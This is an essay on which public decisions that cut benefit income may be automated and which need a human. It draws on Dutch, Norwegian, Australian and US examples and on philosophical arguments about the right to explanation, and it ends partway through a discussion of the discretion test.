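# Which public decisions that reduce people's income may be automated, and which need a human

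## How public bodies reduce incomes and where computers enter the decision

Public bodies pay pensions, unemployment and disability benefits, child benefit and help with rent to people who need the money for food and housing. They also make income-reducing decisions, meaning decisions that lower, suspend, cancel, refuse or reclaim money a person lives on. Suspension stops payment until a question about the claim is settled, while cancellation ends the entitlement. A sanction is a cut that an authority imposes because a claimant failed to meet a duty, such as attending an appointment. An overpayment debt is money that the authority says it paid by mistake and now wants back.

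Computers make many of these decisions. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) reports that in the Netherlands a computer decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014 and some 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. A decision counts as automated when no person has a substantial part in it, whatever the technology.

Anyone with power over another person's life must use it for reasons that person can know and contest. Contesting them means disputing the facts, the rule or how the rule was applied, before someone who can change the result.

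### Six steps in a decision

To the claimant a cut is a single event: the payment is smaller than usual, or it does not come. Inside the authority it takes up to six steps:

1. selecting the case for attention
2. establishing the facts
3. applying the rule to those facts
4. using discretion, where the law gives any
5. stopping or lowering the money
6. reviewing the outcome, usually because the claimant objects

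Discretion is the legal power to choose between outcomes based on the individual case. Evaluative judgement means reaching a finding, such as whether an excuse is reasonable, by weighing the circumstances rather than looking it up. An official may need evaluative judgement to establish a fact even when the law gives them no discretion over what follows.

A computer can do any one of these steps while people do the others. The Dutch tax authority has automated selection. Fraud-risk rules in its software set aside roughly one return in ten for an official to examine. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays Dutch child benefit, has also automated fact-gathering. When a municipality registers a birth, the entry goes to the bank, and the bank's computer prepares an application for the parents to check.

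Public bodies pass facts established in this way to one another. In the Netherlands, employers' payroll software sends wage data to the tax authority, whose computer determines each person's official income. Other agencies take that figure from a national database to calculate means-tested payments, so they treat the tax authority's automated decision as a fact. Zouridis and colleagues found that mistakes were then hard to undo. If an authority withdrew a decision that a system had stored as a code, staff could not delete the code and could only attach a note saying it was inaccurate.

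When the rule is a formula, applying it is the easiest step to automate. Discretionary decisions are harder, but an authority can use a computer for the objective elements and leave the rest to an official. The payment is usually an instruction from one computer to another. Even review can be automatic, if the authority just runs the same data through the same program again.

### Rule-based systems, statistical models and language models

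A rule-based system applies conditions that people have written. *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), a consultation paper from the Australian Attorney-General's Department, gives the example of a payment that the law grants to applicants over 18. The program works out the applicant's age from identity documents and approves the payment if the applicant is over 18. The department says most automated decision-making in the Australian federal government is of this relatively simple kind.

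A data match only compares two sets of records and flags people whose entries disagree. By the mid-2000s, Dutch authorities were looking for benefit fraud by comparing the water use at an address with the number of people who claimed to live there (Zajko, 2023, *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*). A mismatch is a reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether the claimant lied, the meter failed or somebody was away.

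A statistical model scores or sorts cases using patterns learned from past data. The Attorney-General's Department gives the example of a payment that the law reserves for charitable purposes. The program infers whether a new application qualifies from earlier applications and officials' decisions on them, without anyone writing a full definition of "charitable". The department warns that even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result.

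In welfare offices, according to Zajko, rules are broadly suited to screening for eligibility, and learned patterns to searching for suspected fraud. Denmark's benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark, uses machine-learning models to look for suspected fraud among people who receive child benefit. *Udbetaling Danmark som digital forvaltning* (2024), a legal article, argues that those models discriminate by gender and that outsiders have very little access to the criteria.

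A language model is a statistical model that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue or answer the text it is given. A benefits office might use one to summarise a claimant's letter, run a chatbot or draft the notice of a decision. *Getting people involved in welfare automation*, a brief from AUTO-WELF, a research project in eight European countries, includes language models, decision trees and predictive risk scores among the systems in European welfare automation. Language models pose a particular risk to people who want to contest a decision, because a draft notice can appear to give the reasons for the decision even if those reasons played no part in it.

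Even simple systems can be hard to explain. Zouridis and colleagues describe two Dutch agencies whose programs only did calculations, but programmers had been adding to the software for so many years that even the agencies' IT experts could not isolate the decision rules.

### Five sample decisions

The following decisions differ in how much of the work consists of looking things up and how much of it calls for judgement.

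1. An authority updates its rates and income limits each year, and a program recalculates every award. A pensioner's rent supplement falls by €3 a week because her state pension has gone up.
2. An employer reports wages for a man on unemployment benefit. A program reads the wage record and lowers his next payment by a formula.
3. A claimant does not reply to a letter asking for documents, and the authority suspends her benefit.
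4. A claimant misses an appointment at the job centre. The authority imposes a sanction unless he had a good reason.
5. An authority concludes that it paid a family too much two years ago. It calculates an overpayment debt and recovers it in instalments from the family's present benefit.

### One suspension, step by step

The claimant who does not reply is 58. She receives €210 a week and spends €130 of it on rent. All amounts and dates here are fictitious.

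On Sunday 1 March 2026 a program goes through the current claims and selects hers for a check. It might have used a rule (such as selecting every claim older than two years), a data match, or a statistical model that gave her claim a high score. A letter dated 2 March asks her for three months of bank statements by 16 March.

She has been in hospital since 27 February and never sees the letter. On 17 March the computer searches for a document under her claim number and finds none, and the decision has no other factual basis. The record would look the same if she had posted the statements and a clerk had scanned them into someone else's file.

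Under the regulation, the authority *may* suspend payment when a claimant has not answered within 14 days. The program correctly applies the time limit by comparing two dates. But the word "may" also allows the authority not to suspend. An official could extend the deadline or telephone the claimant, and might notice that she answered every earlier letter within a week. This authority's program suspends payment in all cases, so whoever specified the software made the choice for every claimant before any of them had missed a deadline.

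On Friday 20 March her payment does not arrive. She comes home on 24 March, finds the letter, and phones the next day to ask for a review. An official opens the file on 14 April, accepts the hospital's record as a good reason and lifts the suspension. On 17 April she receives her normal €210 plus €840 for the four payments she missed. By then she is €520 behind with the rent. If she had stayed in hospital another month, the authority might have cancelled the benefit, and she would have had to make a new claim.

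### How power moved from officials to designers

In an older office, the official handling the file would have made the choice that the word "may" allows. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, traced what happened to that power in two Dutch operations, student grants and traffic fines. They started from the "street-level bureaucrat", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has substantial discretion over what those citizens receive.

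Grant officials once had wide discretion. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts. They gave a young woman less than a young man, reasoning that she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that the student could pay for his own education.

The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print decisions. Automating each stage forced it to standardise the earlier ones, and by the early 1980s officials "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed, although they were still formally responsible. In 1986 a new Student Finance Act set out the assessment in detail. Clerks now typed in the forms and the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call this a screen-level bureaucracy. Once students began to enter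 their own data, the clerks began to disappear too, leaving a system-level bureaucracy, in which staff build and link the systems, answer questions and handle objections.

Discretion remained, because someone had to decide what a vague term in the statute would mean in the program and which databases the program would consult. The designers of the student grant system wrote their interpretation of the statute's travel-expense scheme into an algorithm, and the administrative court rejected that interpretation. A misreading in the software affects everyone to whom the provision applies, rather than only the cases handled by one official.

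The traffic fines are closer to an income cut, because the state takes money. A driver who could prove that a road sign had been missing used to have a chance of a lower fine from the prosecutor. Under the 1990 system, the amount was fixed whatever the circumstances, and an official first looked at the case only on appeal. Bovens and Zouridis welcome the end of decisions based on officials' personal preferences, but they see a new kind of arbitrariness in rules that no one can bend for an unusual case. They hold that government owes citizens a satisfactory explanation of why the law and its application are just, but they accept that a large welfare state can no longer give one in every case. As substitutes, they look to hardship clauses, outside supervision of the systems and public access to the decision trees. Their two examples cannot settle whether this concession can extend to a person's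 weekly income, because a mistaken speeding fine seldom leaves anyone unable to pay the rent.

Later research suggests that the transfer was not complete. Zouridis and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Jorna and Wagenaar, who found that front-line staff in such agencies still had room for interpretation, although it was hidden. Staff who enter the data can also still influence the result. Formal authority has not moved either, because a minister or senior manager must approve each new application or link. The 2020 account adds that data analysts also have wide latitude when they search the agency's records for patterns and suggest whom to check. Software often selects the cases that officials then decide.

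### Substantive involvement and a signature

The grant official of the early 1980s shows why a person's presence is not enough to make human involvement substantive. Involvement is substantive when the person looks at the case, has the time and information to judge it, and can change the outcome. A person who only signs the computer's result has nominal involvement.

The Attorney-General's Department describes several arrangements in which an official signs off on the decision. In one, the computer extracts data without analysing it and the official makes the decision. In another, the computer proposes a decision and the official does a separate analysis before signing. In a third, the official agrees to the computer's recommendation after little or no analysis. These arrangements may be impossible to tell apart from outside, because the claimant always receives a letter with an official's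 name on it. The department also recognises that an automated step may influence the final decision so much that it warrants the same safeguards as full automation.

Suppose that, in the invented suspension, the authority had put an official in charge on 17 March and given them an hour to approve a list of 400 claimants who had not replied, or nine seconds for each claimant. The official would have had the legal power to spare the woman in hospital, but no practical way to find out she was there. Partial automation can also cause errors. Bovens and Zouridis cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000) on officials who used expert systems, which are programs that guide a legal assessment. Most errors occurred where the program supported only part of the assessment, because the officials relied on it too heavily.

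The timing of human involvement matters as well as its quality. Unless an official judges the case before the money stops, a human considers it only after the claimant has challenged the outcome. The official who restored the €210 a week met every requirement of substantive involvement, but did so 25 days after the first missed payment.

### The administrative case for automation

Authorities have good reasons to automate. Benefit law is complicated and changes often, staff leave, training is limited, and backlogs keep people waiting for money they need. The Attorney-General's Department argues that a well-designed system can decide large numbers of cases faster, more accurately and more consistently than people can, in some matters almost instantly. The Dutch grant files support the claim about consistency, since a program that contains no rule about sewing would not reduce a woman's grant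 because she sews.

Automation can also pay people who have not applied for a benefit and may not know it exists. *Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) describes how Norway has done this with child benefit since 1998. When a newborn enters the national resident register, a computer at Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, creates a claim. Nav notifies the parent that payment is about to begin, so that she can point out a mistake, and caseworkers routinely check new claims for irregularities. If nobody objects, the money starts the month after the birth.

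The scheme suits a computer because eligibility is simple: a child under 18, a parent who takes care of the child, and legal residence in Norway. In 2019 the system identified 36,583 recipients automatically, while another 16,840 people, or 31.5% of the total, obtained the benefit by applying. Parents must apply if, for example, the child was born abroad, the mother is not registered as resident, or the father has received the benefit for other children. Larsson and Haldar note that the growing number of foreign workers has reduced the share of parents covered automatically. According to Nav's web page *Child benefit* (January 2025), automatic payments start no later than two months after birth, while an ordinary application is expected to take four months to process and an application under European Economic Area rules nine months.

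Larsson and Haldar explain the gap as a choice. In their view, an automatic scheme can achieve only two of three aims: including everyone entitled, avoiding payments to people who are not, and carrying out a law that legislators wrote without regard to what computers handle well. Nav gave up full inclusion to avoid wrong payments. In doubtful cases the parent therefore has to apply, and a caseworker decides; the computer does not refuse the benefit itself.

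If Nav let the computer pay in doubtful cases, more families would receive money without asking, but some of them would have no right to it. They would have to notice the error, report it and pay the money back, and those who had already spent it would have an overpayment debt.

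## Why a person is owed reasons, and whether a human must give them

The woman in hospital got all her money back. If she still has a complaint, it is partly about the rent arrears and partly about how the authority used its power, because it stopped her income before hearing her side. Philosophers who write about explanation have worked out why using power in this way is grounds for complaint. Whether a human had to make the decision is a separate question.

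### The argument in premises

1. An authority that can lower or stop the money a person lives on has power over that person.
2. Power over a person is permissible only if those who hold it can justify its use to her.
3. Power is objectionable, even when officials use it well, if nothing but their goodwill restrains them.
4. A person can restrain the authority in her own case only if she can learn the reason for its decision and dispute it.
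5. The authority therefore owes her a reason that she can know and contest.

The first premise follows from the definition of power in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar 2022), under which A has power over B when A can shape B's prospects and options and B cannot do the same to A. The authority can stop the claimant's income, but she has no control over the authority's.

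The second premise comes from Rainer Forst's *The Right to Justification* (2012), which holds that people subject to power have a basic right to a justification they could not reasonably reject. Nobody may claim for himself what he refuses to others or leave out the objections of those affected. Lazar thinks justification is not enough. An authority may be right that a family received too much money, but have reached that result by a rule it should not have applied or through an office with no power to decide. He therefore also asks for procedural legitimacy, which includes clear public rules, proper evidence and like treatment of like cases, and for proper authority, meaning that the political community has authorised this body to decide.

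In Lazar's view, officials have authority only if people can find out that they have it. He imagines a town that secretly picks 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. One of them orders you to pick up litter you did not drop. He cannot show that he is a constable, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority. A family that receives a demand for repayment from a contractor's computer is in much the same position if nobody can trace who authorised the calculation.

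The third premise comes from Philip Pettit. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argues that a slave with a kindly master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, a condition Pettit calls domination. Lazar uses a weaker idea of liberty, protection from wrongful interference and the risk of it, but he too would overthrow a wise and benign dictator, for the sake of equality and collective self-determination. So one can accept the premise without accepting Pettit's whole theory.

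*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh 2022) defends the fourth premise. Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on decision-makers that protects a weighty and widespread interest better than the alternatives would, and at a tolerable burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in the rules, plan one's conduct around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Her opening example is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns the charge against him, and she stresses that bureaucracies were opaque long before they had computers. *The Rule of Law and the Importance of Procedure* (Waldron 2011) gives a reason that has less to do with usefulness. Waldron argues that applying a rule to a person differs from dealing with a dangerous animal or a derelict house because the person has a view of the matter, which officials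 must consider at a hearing.

Vredenburgh thinks the individual can demand an explanation, while Lazar thinks it is mainly the political community that can. On Lazar's view, an authority can often meet its duty by showing that its decision system is sound, without explaining every decision. He also thinks that a person whose treatment was justified in substance will often have no valid complaint about an improper procedure, though the public still will. For decisions that reduce people's income, explaining the system to the public is not enough. A parliament can object to the software after reading a published account of it, but a claimant cannot learn from that account which document the authority thinks is missing. *No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming article, goes further than Lazar and denies that people have such a right in most cases, including a right to explanations of specific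 bureaucratic decisions.

None of the five statements contains the word "human".

### What dependence on the payment adds

Vredenburgh holds that people have a right to an explanation only from institutions they cannot avoid, and only when the stakes are high. A benefits authority meets both conditions, since a claimant cannot take her claim elsewhere and her income is at stake. Vredenburgh sets a stricter standard for decisions that distribute harms or entitlements than for those that distribute advantages such as jobs, which an applicant can seek from several employers. For harms and entitlements, she would rule out an opaque procedure if people have no opportunity to understand how to comply with the rules.

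Social security is also a right under international law. *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, an article on automated decisions and human rights, cites Article 9 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises this right for everyone. The United States has signed the covenant but not ratified it.

Delay also does more harm to people who depend on the payment. The woman in hospital has €80 a week left after rent, so if her income is cut by more than that, she can't pay her full rent even if she buys no food. The longer a dispute lasts, the less money she has to pursue it. Someone waiting for a tax refund can live on their salary during an appeal.

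Even Huq (2020), the main opponent of a right to a human decision, grants much of this. *A Right to a Human Decision* counts the loss of basic income among the most compelling circumstances for such a right, but argues that the right fails there too. People who depend on a payment also need it to arrive quickly, and they draw on the same budget as those who receive money by mistake. Their dependence makes both wrongful cuts and delays more harmful, so it cannot by itself show that an official should make the decision.

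### Four demands, and whether a machine could meet them

The duty to give a reason that a person can know and contest contains four demands:

- She can know the reason.
- It is the reason that actually operated.
- She can dispute it before someone able to change the result.
- Someone answers for it.

A rule-based system does well at letting people know the reason for a decision. The authority's letter to the woman could state exactly what the program had checked and failed to find. Vredenburgh asks for a general account of the rule and the main considerations in its favour, not for the code. If the system is a complicated statistical model, a programmer can sometimes build a simpler model that gives similar results and explain that instead, but the explanation may mislead if the simpler model is inaccurate.

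Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, expect American courts to accept less. They think an agency can probably satisfy its duty to give reasons by explaining in general terms how it designed the algorithm and what data the algorithm uses. Such an explanation would tell the woman that the authority checks claims against a deadline, but not that it believed she had sent nothing.

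Claimants may not understand the reason for a decision even when it is printed on the notice. Vredenburgh gives the example of Indiana, which tried to automate decisions on welfare eligibility. Claimants received notices of "failure to cooperate", and a state senator complained that they could no longer ring a caseworker to find out which paper or signature was missing. Vredenburgh concludes that people need free experts and advocates. This supports having a human help the claimant, but that person need not make the decision.

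An authority can give a plausible, lawful reason that is not the actual reason for its decision. "You did not send the documents" would be false if a clerk had misfiled them. Even if it were true, a truthful letter would also mention that the authority has chosen to suspend payments whenever documents are not sent.

Vredenburgh thinks that people seldom need to know what led the decision-maker to its decision in their own case. Her example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that calculated debts by averaging a person's yearly income across fortnights. This assumed a steady income, but many claimants had seasonal or irregular work. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct their debts without a detailed account of how each one arose. Lazar goes further and wants evidence that the decision responded to considerations that matter, and that a trivial change in the data would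 not have reversed it. The effect of such a change is easier to test in a program, because an authority can alter one entry and run the case again, whereas an official cannot decide the same case again without remembering the first attempt.

Much of that advantage disappears if a language model writes the reasons. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan by Nevada's employment department to cut the time for a ruling on unemployment benefit from three hours to five minutes. A generative AI tool uses hearing transcripts and documents to recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and attaches its analysis. A human referee reviews the recommendation and signs or revises it. If the referee signs because the draft reads well, the text doesn't record how she weighed the evidence, and it may not record how the model arrived at the recommendation either.

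Vredenburgh points out that people who are refused a benefit need a right of appeal as well as an explanation. The explanation alone cannot overturn the refusal, and a right of appeal is of little use to people who cannot tell whether they should appeal. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure.

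A program can handle some disputes. If the claimant uploads the missing bank statements, it can search again and restore the payment, so in that case it is "able to change the result". But a claimant may also object that the programmers misread the law, as the designers of the Dutch student grant system did with travel expenses. Running the case again would repeat the misreading, so that objection needs someone with power over the program. Huq replies that hearings often add nothing, because the law has already limited which facts count. That fairly describes a wage formula once the wage is correct, but the word "may" in the suspension rule leaves room for other facts to count.

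A human must be answerable for automated decisions, because a program cannot resign, pay compensation or lose an election. Lazar warns that complicated systems make it easy to hide who was responsible, and he wants an audit trail showing what each person contributed and who authorised the systems. But a human need not decide each case, because the minister who approved the system can answer for all its results. Huq adds that people choose a statistical model's training data, features and goal, so its decisions have human reasons behind them, though these came earlier. Those reasons may explain why the authority has the policy, but where the law calls for attention to the individual case, they do not explain why the authority applied it to a woman in hospital.

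### Three conclusions about where the human belongs

The weakest conclusion is that it is enough for a human to handle the review. This also assumes that the authority's program cannot consider some objections, since otherwise running it again would be enough. It further assumes that the claimant loses nothing important by waiting, which may be true for a correction of a few euros but was false for the woman in hospital, because she fell behind with the rent.

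Review also protects only those who ask for it. Huq argues that wealth, education and social class will often be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases. He uses this point to argue against a right to human review, but it is at least as strong an argument against relying on review as the only safeguard.

Requiring a human to review the case before a cut is a stronger requirement. Its supporters must show that later repayment does not cancel the wrong of leaving someone without money in the meantime, and that human review would achieve something a simple delay would not. If the gap in payment is the only problem, a program could announce and explain the cut, then keep paying until the claimant had had a fair time to object. The man whose employer reported the wrong wage would read the letter and send his payslip while still being paid.

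An announcement would not have helped the woman in hospital, who would have missed it as she missed the first letter. The authority made the cut because she had not replied, and it would have taken a second failure to reply as confirmation. She needed someone to ask why a claimant who had always replied had stopped. The argument for involving a human before a cut is therefore stronger when the authority relies on silence or must judge an excuse than when it relies on a figure the claimant can check.

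The strongest conclusion, that a human must make every adverse decision, holds only if the authority owes claimants another person's judgement, however accurate the decision and however easily they can correct it. Waldron's account of the hearing comes closest to supporting this premise. But a pensioner whose rent supplement falls by €3 after the annual update can still have a hearing on request, even if no official made the decision. Lazar and Vredenburgh do not supply the premise either, since Lazar allows authorities to justify whole decision systems and Vredenburgh accepts only duties that impose a tolerable burden. If a human had to make every award that an authority recalculates each January, officials would most likely sign the results without judging each case.

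### The case against requiring a human

Coglianese and Lai begin with the failings of the people whom automation would replace. Officials tire and forget, look for evidence that supports what they already believe, give too much weight to recent, memorable cases, and show racial and gender bias. Groups often exaggerate these tendencies and add failings of their own, such as suppressing dissent for the sake of agreement. The examples include American judges, whose sentences vary with the defendant's race. They also include disability benefits officials, whose decisions differ markedly from one official to the next, so a claimant's income may depend on which official decides her case.

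An automated system can apply the same standard across a country, and Coglianese and Lai argue that repairing one algorithm may be easier than retraining thousands of staff. They do not claim that an algorithm will always do better. An agency should first check that it has enough relevant data and a precise goal, then compare the proposed system with its own current performance on the task. "Reasonableness" is not a precise enough goal unless someone defines it mathematically. The need for a precise goal rules out automating much of benefit law, such as deciding whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, unless the authority first replaces the question with a narrower one.

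Huq considers and rejects four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning, and wider social effects. On accuracy, he cites studies in which statistical tools made fewer mistakes than judges, for example in predicting how defendants released before trial would behave. On reasons, he observes that the state often acts without giving any. For example, judges rule on objections to evidence without explanation, and the US Supreme Court declines most appeals the same way.

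His argument about dignity is less familiar. An official in a busy welfare office may quickly judge a claimant, dislike her and make her recite her failings to a stranger. Some people may prefer a machine because it does not look down on anybody. He also finds that Waldron's work on dignity, which he reads as a rejection of certain kinds of social ranking, does not obviously apply to algorithms.

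The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose story he takes from a book by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she lost federal housing assistance until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq accepts that the case is troubling but argues that letting everyone in her position demand a human reviewer could increase the total number of errors. Reviewers would help some people like her, but they would also believe some who had no right to the money.

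Human review can reduce wrongful cuts but increase total errors. In a hypothetical example, a machine makes 1,000 cuts, 50 of them wrong. Officials review them all and reverse 40 of the wrong cuts, but also 57 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 10 wrongful cuts and 57 wrongful payments, or 67 errors instead of 50.

Huq gives a similar real case, the US federal sentencing guidelines, which are in effect a simple algorithm. In 2005 the Supreme Court made them advisory, which gave judges more room to depart from them. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Huq also cites studies of probation officers whose overrides made risk assessments less accurate.

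Huq proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" in place of a human decision. The system making it would have to meet standards of due process, privacy and equality. Authorities would inspect its code, test how it behaves in use and correct it for everyone at once. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* says Huq argues for a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

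### Replies

A count of errors gives every error the same weight. In the invented example, review restored 40 people's income but also led to 57 payments to people who should not have had them. If a wrongful cut does more than about 1.4 times the harm of a wrongful payment, the review was worth having. A wrongful cut seems likely to do that much more harm to people with no savings, although whether review is worthwhile also depends on the size of the payments and the cost of the reviewers. Huq rightly objects that money paid by mistake could have gone to someone in need. But he also cites the criminal standard of proof to show that the law tolerates some errors, and that standard exists because wrongly convicting someone is worse than wrongly letting someone go. The same reasoning can justify extra protection against wrongful cuts.

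Huq's evidence also fits prediction better than most benefit administration. He writes about machine learning, and the studies he relies on concern predictions of who will offend or fail to appear in court. A program that suspends a claimant's benefits for not sending bank statements does not make a prediction. Its accuracy depends on the scanning, the records and the wording of the rule, and a study of bail decisions cannot show whether those are reliable. Huq would also not let machines make decisions that require ethical or morally charged judgement, and many sanctions require it.

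Lazar answers the argument from accuracy by considering medicine, where most people would choose a treatment that works over one a doctor can explain. He thinks this is reasonable because researchers can verify the treatment in trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients want the same thing. An authority looking for overpayments meets these conditions less well. It can check some of its results against a later investigation, but it has an interest in saving money that the claimant does not share.

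Lazar answers the complaint that humans are opaque too by arguing that institutions can explain decisions without seeing into anyone's mind. An official can state which procedure she followed, what evidence she used, what rationale she gave and who authorised her to decide. The reply succeeds, but it also helps the case for machines because, as Lazar accepts, algorithmic systems could in principle meet the same requirements. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which the case for replacing flawed humans leaves out. Their argument has force when a sanction depends on a family crisis, but very little when the rate of a pension changes.

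Authorities can both repair the system and hear the individual. Kaminski and Urban present their right of contestation as an addition to systemic regulation. Vredenburgh adds that, in practice, an adviser who sees many claimants can notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. Huq allows that individual reviews may help to diagnose faults, though he would spend most of the available money on testing. If they do help, an authority that abolished them would lose one way of finding out that its system was badly calibrated.

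### A language model that hears objections

If a language model had telephoned the woman on 16 March, reached her sister, learned about the hospital, asked for a record and cancelled the suspension before it took effect, she would have had four weeks earlier what the official gave her on 14 April. If claimants need humans only because machines cannot listen, weigh an excuse or explain themselves, they no longer need humans wherever a machine can do these things well. How well current models and human checkers do them has to be measured. Huq suspects that people want a human listener partly out of habit, and that what seems insensitive now will seem ordinary to the next generation.

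A model that can write convincing reasons for accepting the hospital record can usually write convincing reasons for rejecting it, so well-written reasons are poor evidence of how the decision was made. The authority would have to show in some other way that the record changed the outcome, for instance by running the case again without it. This is a technical problem that engineers may solve.

The other possible reason to require a human is about power, and better models do not remove it. Lazar notes that software concentrates control. The head of the company behind COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use, can influence decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one definition of fairness over another. In a benefits office with 500 officials, a minister who wants fewer excuses accepted has to persuade 500 people, and some will object or resign. If a language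 model assesses the excuses, she only needs to change one instruction. The model may treat every claimant patiently and generously, but only for as long as whoever controls it allows, so claimants are in the position of people living under Pettit's kindly master.

Officials restrain the minister imperfectly, since they also follow instructions from above, and there are other ways to limit the minister's power. Parliament could fix the model's instructions by law and require their publication. A tribunal could hear appeals with its own staff and model. The worry about power therefore supports having a reviewer whom the authority does not control and a person who answers for the system. It would support requiring a human to decide every cut only if no one but a fellow citizen may exercise this kind of power over another. Lazar's account does not establish that, because he holds that authority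 comes from authorisation, and a legislature could in principle authorise a program.

One argument might support requiring a human. The legal theorist T.R.S. Allan connects the law's moral claim on citizens' allegiance with their participation in its procedures as responsible equals. Huq does not find this compelling, but he concedes in a footnote that he has no complete response, since he offers no theory of what makes a state legitimate. Someone who accepts Allan's view has a reason to want a human to hear the case even when a machine would decide more accurately, at least when the authority proposes to cancel a person's whole income. The human would also have to be free to disagree with the machine. Under the Nevada plan, the department investigates the discrepancy when a referee rejects the tool's recommendation, but the plan as AUSPUBLAW quotes it mentions no investigation when she agrees.

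## Six proposed tests for where automation should stop

Designers of a benefits system need a test that staff can apply to each kind of decision before programming starts. Six candidates appear in legal scholarship and official guidance. Some are explicit proposals, and others are stricter versions of duties that authorities already have.

1. Discretion test: automate only where there is no discretion or evaluative judgement.
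2. Benefit test: automate only outcomes that favour the person.
3. Severity test: require a human where the loss is severe or hard to undo.
4. Record test: automate only where the record states the very fact the rule asks about.
5. Reason test: automate only where the reason given to the person is the reason that operated.
6. Access test: automate only where the person can reach a human before the money stops.

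### The discretion test

The American law professor Danielle Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, derives this test from an older distinction between rules and standards. A rule fixes the outcome in advance for a given set of facts, as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves the outcome to whoever applies it afterwards. Software always fixes outcomes in advance, so an agency that automates a policy has chosen to govern by rules. Citron thinks this is a good choice where consistency matters more than flexibility, or where officials' prejudice is a bigger risk than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should prompt doubt. She would not automate standards, particularly policies that let people plead circumstances the software cannot anticipate.

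The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2019 edition), a guide for Australian federal agencies, lists four signs that a statute gives an official discretion: a choice between several options, the word "may", a broad standard such as "fit and proper person", and a condition that the official must be satisfied of something. It also cites the Administrative Review Council, a government advisory body, which thought in 2004 that computers should generally make only non-discretionary decisions. In 2019 the Ombudsman noted that the courts had not settled whether an official must exercise every discretion personally. The Ombudsman was more cautious in the next edition, *Automated Decision Making* (2025), telling agencies not to automate discretion until they have independent external legal advice.

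The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney wants parliament to write the test into law. Its submission to a Senate committee, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), concerns a bill on the scheme that funds support for disabled Australians. The bill would allow computer programs to exercise discretion, which the institute believes no Australian law has expressly done before. The submission gives the example of a benefit for everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database. A computer can look up the name at least as accurately as a clerk. But if the benefit is only for citizens at risk of poverty, someone has to judge how likely poverty is. The institute would generally not let computers make that kind of judgement, except where automated discretion is clearly and unambiguously to the person's benefit.

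Three independent arguments support the test. The first is about competence. Brennan and colleagues argue that simple programs force people into fixed categories, and that more sophisticated ones rarely assess an unusual person well because they rely on patterns in past data. The claim about sophisticated programs is weaker, because a current language model can read a hospital letter that no programmer foresaw. The second argument is about legitimacy. Calo and Citron (2021) argue in *The Automated Administrative State* that legislatures hand power to agencies because agencies have expertise and can adapt, so an agency that gives up both to a program undermines the case for its own authority. They would still let agencies adopt tools that strengthen their expertise and ability to adapt.

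The remaining argument is about justice. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. If he is right, more training data will not help, because a model learns by generalising from other people's cases.

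The obvious reply is that discretion also produces unequal treatment, and *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) offers some evidence from the courts. Researchers fitted many simple decision trees to each judge's past rulings, then ran them on every other judge's cases. The trees fitted to one judge's rulings suggested that two colleagues decided differently. The researchers also used two judges' models to predict outcomes for the same cases and counted the disagreements, which guards against the objection that the judges merely had different cases. However, the models can use only what the court recorded, and a judge may have reacted to something unrecorded.

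Binns himself identifies a related problem, which is that if human judgement enters an automated process unevenly, some people get individual justice and others do not. Citron concedes that a prejudiced official may do more consistent harm to one group than a badly written program, whose errors harm some people and favour others. She would structure officials' discretion with a screen that lists the factors they should consider and requires them to enter their reasons and the weight they gave each factor. That would make unequal treatment easier to find, but officials could still invent respectable reasons.

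The discretion test works well for cases like the missed appointment. The computer has a record that the claimant was absent, but the legal question is whether he had a good reason. *Automated decision making* (2025), a note from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal statutes, gives a closely related question, whether a person "has made reasonable efforts", as an example of an evaluative decision. Santow and Sacher, writing for UTS (2026), say that a calculator is better than longhand for a complicated sum, but that weighing factors has no single right answer for a calculator to find.

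The test fails when nobody notices the discretion. In the invented hospital case, under the regulation, the authority *may* suspend payment after 14 days without a reply. The software specification has to state what happens next, so the policy officer drafting it writes "suspend on day 15". A programmer turns this into a comparison of two dates. The program has no branch for "do not suspend", so the authority no longer uses its discretion, although the regulation still grants it. A few years later, an auditor maps the process, finds a comparison of dates and classes the decision as non-discretionary.

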